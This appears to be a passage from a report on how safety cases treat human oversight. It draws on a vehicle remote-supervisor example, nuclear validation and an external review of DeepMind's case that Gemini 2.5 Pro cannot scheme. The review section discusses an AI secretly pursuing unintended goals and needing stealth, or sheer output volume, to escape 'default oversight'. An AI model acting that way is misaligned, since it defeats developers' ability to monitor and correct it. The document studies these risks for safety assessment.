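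Tests of the remote supervisor need such cases too. Suppose a vehicle has stopped on a railway crossing and can only get off by crossing the centre line. A tractor is approaching slowly in the distance, so the lane is not clear for the whole manoeuvre and the rule requires the supervisor to refuse, which would leave the passengers on the tracks. A test with only ordinary obstacles would not show whether supervisors recognise this danger or believe they may break the rule to avoid it.

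### A safety case that assumed oversight

Test results become part of a safety case only when someone explains which claims they support. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and that its tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

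In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how six reviewers from outside the company spent about four person-months examining the argument. The reviewers looked for "defeaters", doubts that could change the conclusion, and built arguments for the opposite conclusion.

One of these concerned human oversight. DeepMind's argument about stealth relied on the premise that people under "default oversight" cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found that the case did not adequately specify this oversight, including which teams would use the model, for what purposes, and how anyone would check its work. Its evidence for the premise was a short comparison with how companies supervise employees.

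The reviewers also thought the comparison was weak. AI systems can work faster than employees, make the same mistake in many places at once and produce more than people can realistically review. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 software changes a day and each takes five minutes to check. The company would need about 104 people reviewing changes for eight hours a day. "Default oversight" could mean employing all of them or having one engineer check a few of the changes.

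The reviewers cited two accidents to show that ordinary controls can fail without any stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Someone who wanted to cause such damage deliberately could have used the same route.

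DeepMind had itself identified related doubts about oversight, and the reviewers praised it for publishing an unusually explicit argument. They could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. The criticism of oversight holds either way, because nobody can test "default oversight", or notice that it has got worse, until someone writes down who checks what.

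### The argument for one remote supervisor

Ryan Conmy and colleagues propose a safety case that sets out people's roles explicitly and gives evidence that they can perform their duties, in proportion to the risk each duty reduces. The vehicle company could follow this approach for its supervisors. If the company has lengthened the time limit to 60 seconds, about 0.4 per cent of requests still wait too long.

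The company wants to claim that supervisors with at most ten vehicles each will approve fewer than 1 in 10 of the dangerous crossings that vehicles propose, and that a vehicle will stop safely if nobody answers. The table breaks this into five claims. All the evidence is illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: one named supervisor must check each request, and knows it | A responsibility model in the York notation, shift records, and interviews with supervisors | Managers may also expect the supervisor to watch for faults that vehicles do not report |
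| Capability: supervisors can tell a clear lane from a dangerous one | Training records, and d′ from paired video tests | Skills may fade after the examination |
| Opportunity: they have readable video, enough time and authority to refuse | Measurements of video delay, response times, and records of how managers treat frequent refusers | A flood or a network fault could affect every vehicle at once |
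| Tested performance: they approve fewer than 1 in 10 dangerous crossings | 30 supervisors each met one unannounced hazard during a normal shift in the simulator, and all refused | The staged hazards may be easier to see than real ones |
| Fallback: without an answer, the vehicle stops safely | Track tests, and a survey of the streets it uses | Stopping does not help if the supervisor wrongly approves |

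The company can remove some doubts by changing the job. If managers expect supervisors to notice unreported faults, the company can give that duty to someone else. If a flood could produce ten requests at once, the company can make the vehicles pull in before they send any. It can reduce the doubt about fading skills by retesting supervisors six months later.

The claim about opportunity needs particular care because it is easy to mistake having the right equipment for having the opportunity to act. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The "refuse" button on the supervisor's screen could work every time, while the video arrives too late for anyone to know when to press it.

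More trials of the same kind cannot remove the doubt raised by using staged hazards. The company could instead use recordings of real near-misses, or ask people outside the project to design hazards they expect supervisors to miss. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues recommend that, where possible, neither the participants nor the people running a test know what result to expect. In these trials, an administrator who does not know which request is dangerous cannot reveal it by, for example, leaning towards the screen.

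Wrong approvals are the most serious weakness, because the fallback protects only against a supervisor failing to respond. At 60 requests an hour, with 1 in 500 dangerous, a dangerous request arrives about every eight hours. If supervisors approve 1 in 10 of those, a vehicle makes a dangerous crossing about every 83 hours. The service would then be unacceptable even though the supervisors had passed their test.

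One possible remedy is to let the vehicle override the supervisor, as NuScale's protection system can override an operator. The vehicle would not cross if its own radar detected oncoming traffic, even after the supervisor had approved. If the radar independently caught 99 per cent of the remaining cases, dangerous crossings would fall to about one in 8,300 hours, or roughly one a year of continuous running, and not all of them would end in a collision. But demonstrating 99 per cent would take 299 trials without a miss, and both the radar and the camera could fail to detect a motorcycle hidden behind a van.

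Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers check whether someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from each doubt that remains. For the hidden motorcycle, this means estimating how often one is likely to appear and naming the person who decided the vehicles could run anyway. If nobody will accept the risk, the company could keep its vehicles off streets where parked vans block the view.

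### Watching the operator's part in use

A validation test covers the staff, software and workload on that day. The NRC therefore expects a nuclear plant to monitor human performance throughout its life, to make sure that changes do not seriously reduce safety and that the original conclusions still hold. NuScale left the details of this monitoring to whoever eventually operates its plant. The vehicle company would have to set up its monitoring before it carries passengers.

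Missed hazards are the most important thing to count and the hardest, because supervisors can't report hazards they didn't notice. The company could review a random sample of approvals, but wrong ones are rare. If 1 request in 500 is dangerous and supervisors approve 1 in 10 of those, only 1 request in 5,000 leads to a wrong approval. Reviewing every fiftieth request would find one about every 4,200 hours. Reviewers would find more wrong approvals by concentrating on crossings where the vehicle or an oncoming driver braked hard, although this would leave out mistakes that didn't cause hard braking.

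The company could also add staged requests to normal shifts. A supervisor might see a recorded street with a motorcycle in it, with no real vehicle waiting for the answer. If each of 30 supervisors received one such request a month, the company would have 30 new trials a month under real working conditions. Supervisors would know that tests happen and might pay closer attention to every request. That would be welcome, but the company would lose some of the benefit if it stopped the tests.

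Needless refusals matter too, because they leave vehicles at the kerb, where passengers may step out into traffic. A fall in refusals could come from better judgement or from pressure by managers. The staged requests help to tell which, as long as some show safe crossings.

When a supervisor departs from a rule, the company should record the reason and what the supervisor could see. If several supervisors break the same rule in the same place, the company should examine the rule and the place before it examines the supervisors. An absence of recorded departures may mean that supervisors have stopped reporting them.

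Workload is easier to monitor because the system can log the number of vehicles, overlapping requests and response times. The company needs to look at the busiest quarter-hours as well as the daily average. If it gives each supervisor 12 vehicles instead of 10, then even if nobody has complained, the original test no longer covers the workload.

Changes to the automation can alter the supervisor's job even if the instructions stay the same. Suppose new software handles two-thirds of the requests, all of them safe ones. The supervisor's workload falls from 60 requests an hour to 20, while the share that are dangerous rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 167. The supervisor has more time for each request but gets less practice, and no longer sees the easy cases that showed what a normal street looks like. NuScale planned to consider repeating the relevant part of its validation whenever a change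 might affect the results. The vehicle company could apply the same rule to every software update.

Barrett and colleagues also want a safety case to state how long it remains valid and what observations would invalidate it. For the supervisors, the company might suspend crossings if they miss three or more hazards in a batch of 50 staged ones. If their true miss rate were 2 per cent, a batch would trigger a needless suspension about 8 per cent of the time. If the rate had risen to 10 per cent, a batch would trigger a suspension about 89 per cent of the time. The company would have to choose the threshold before the first batch so that the results could not influence its choice.
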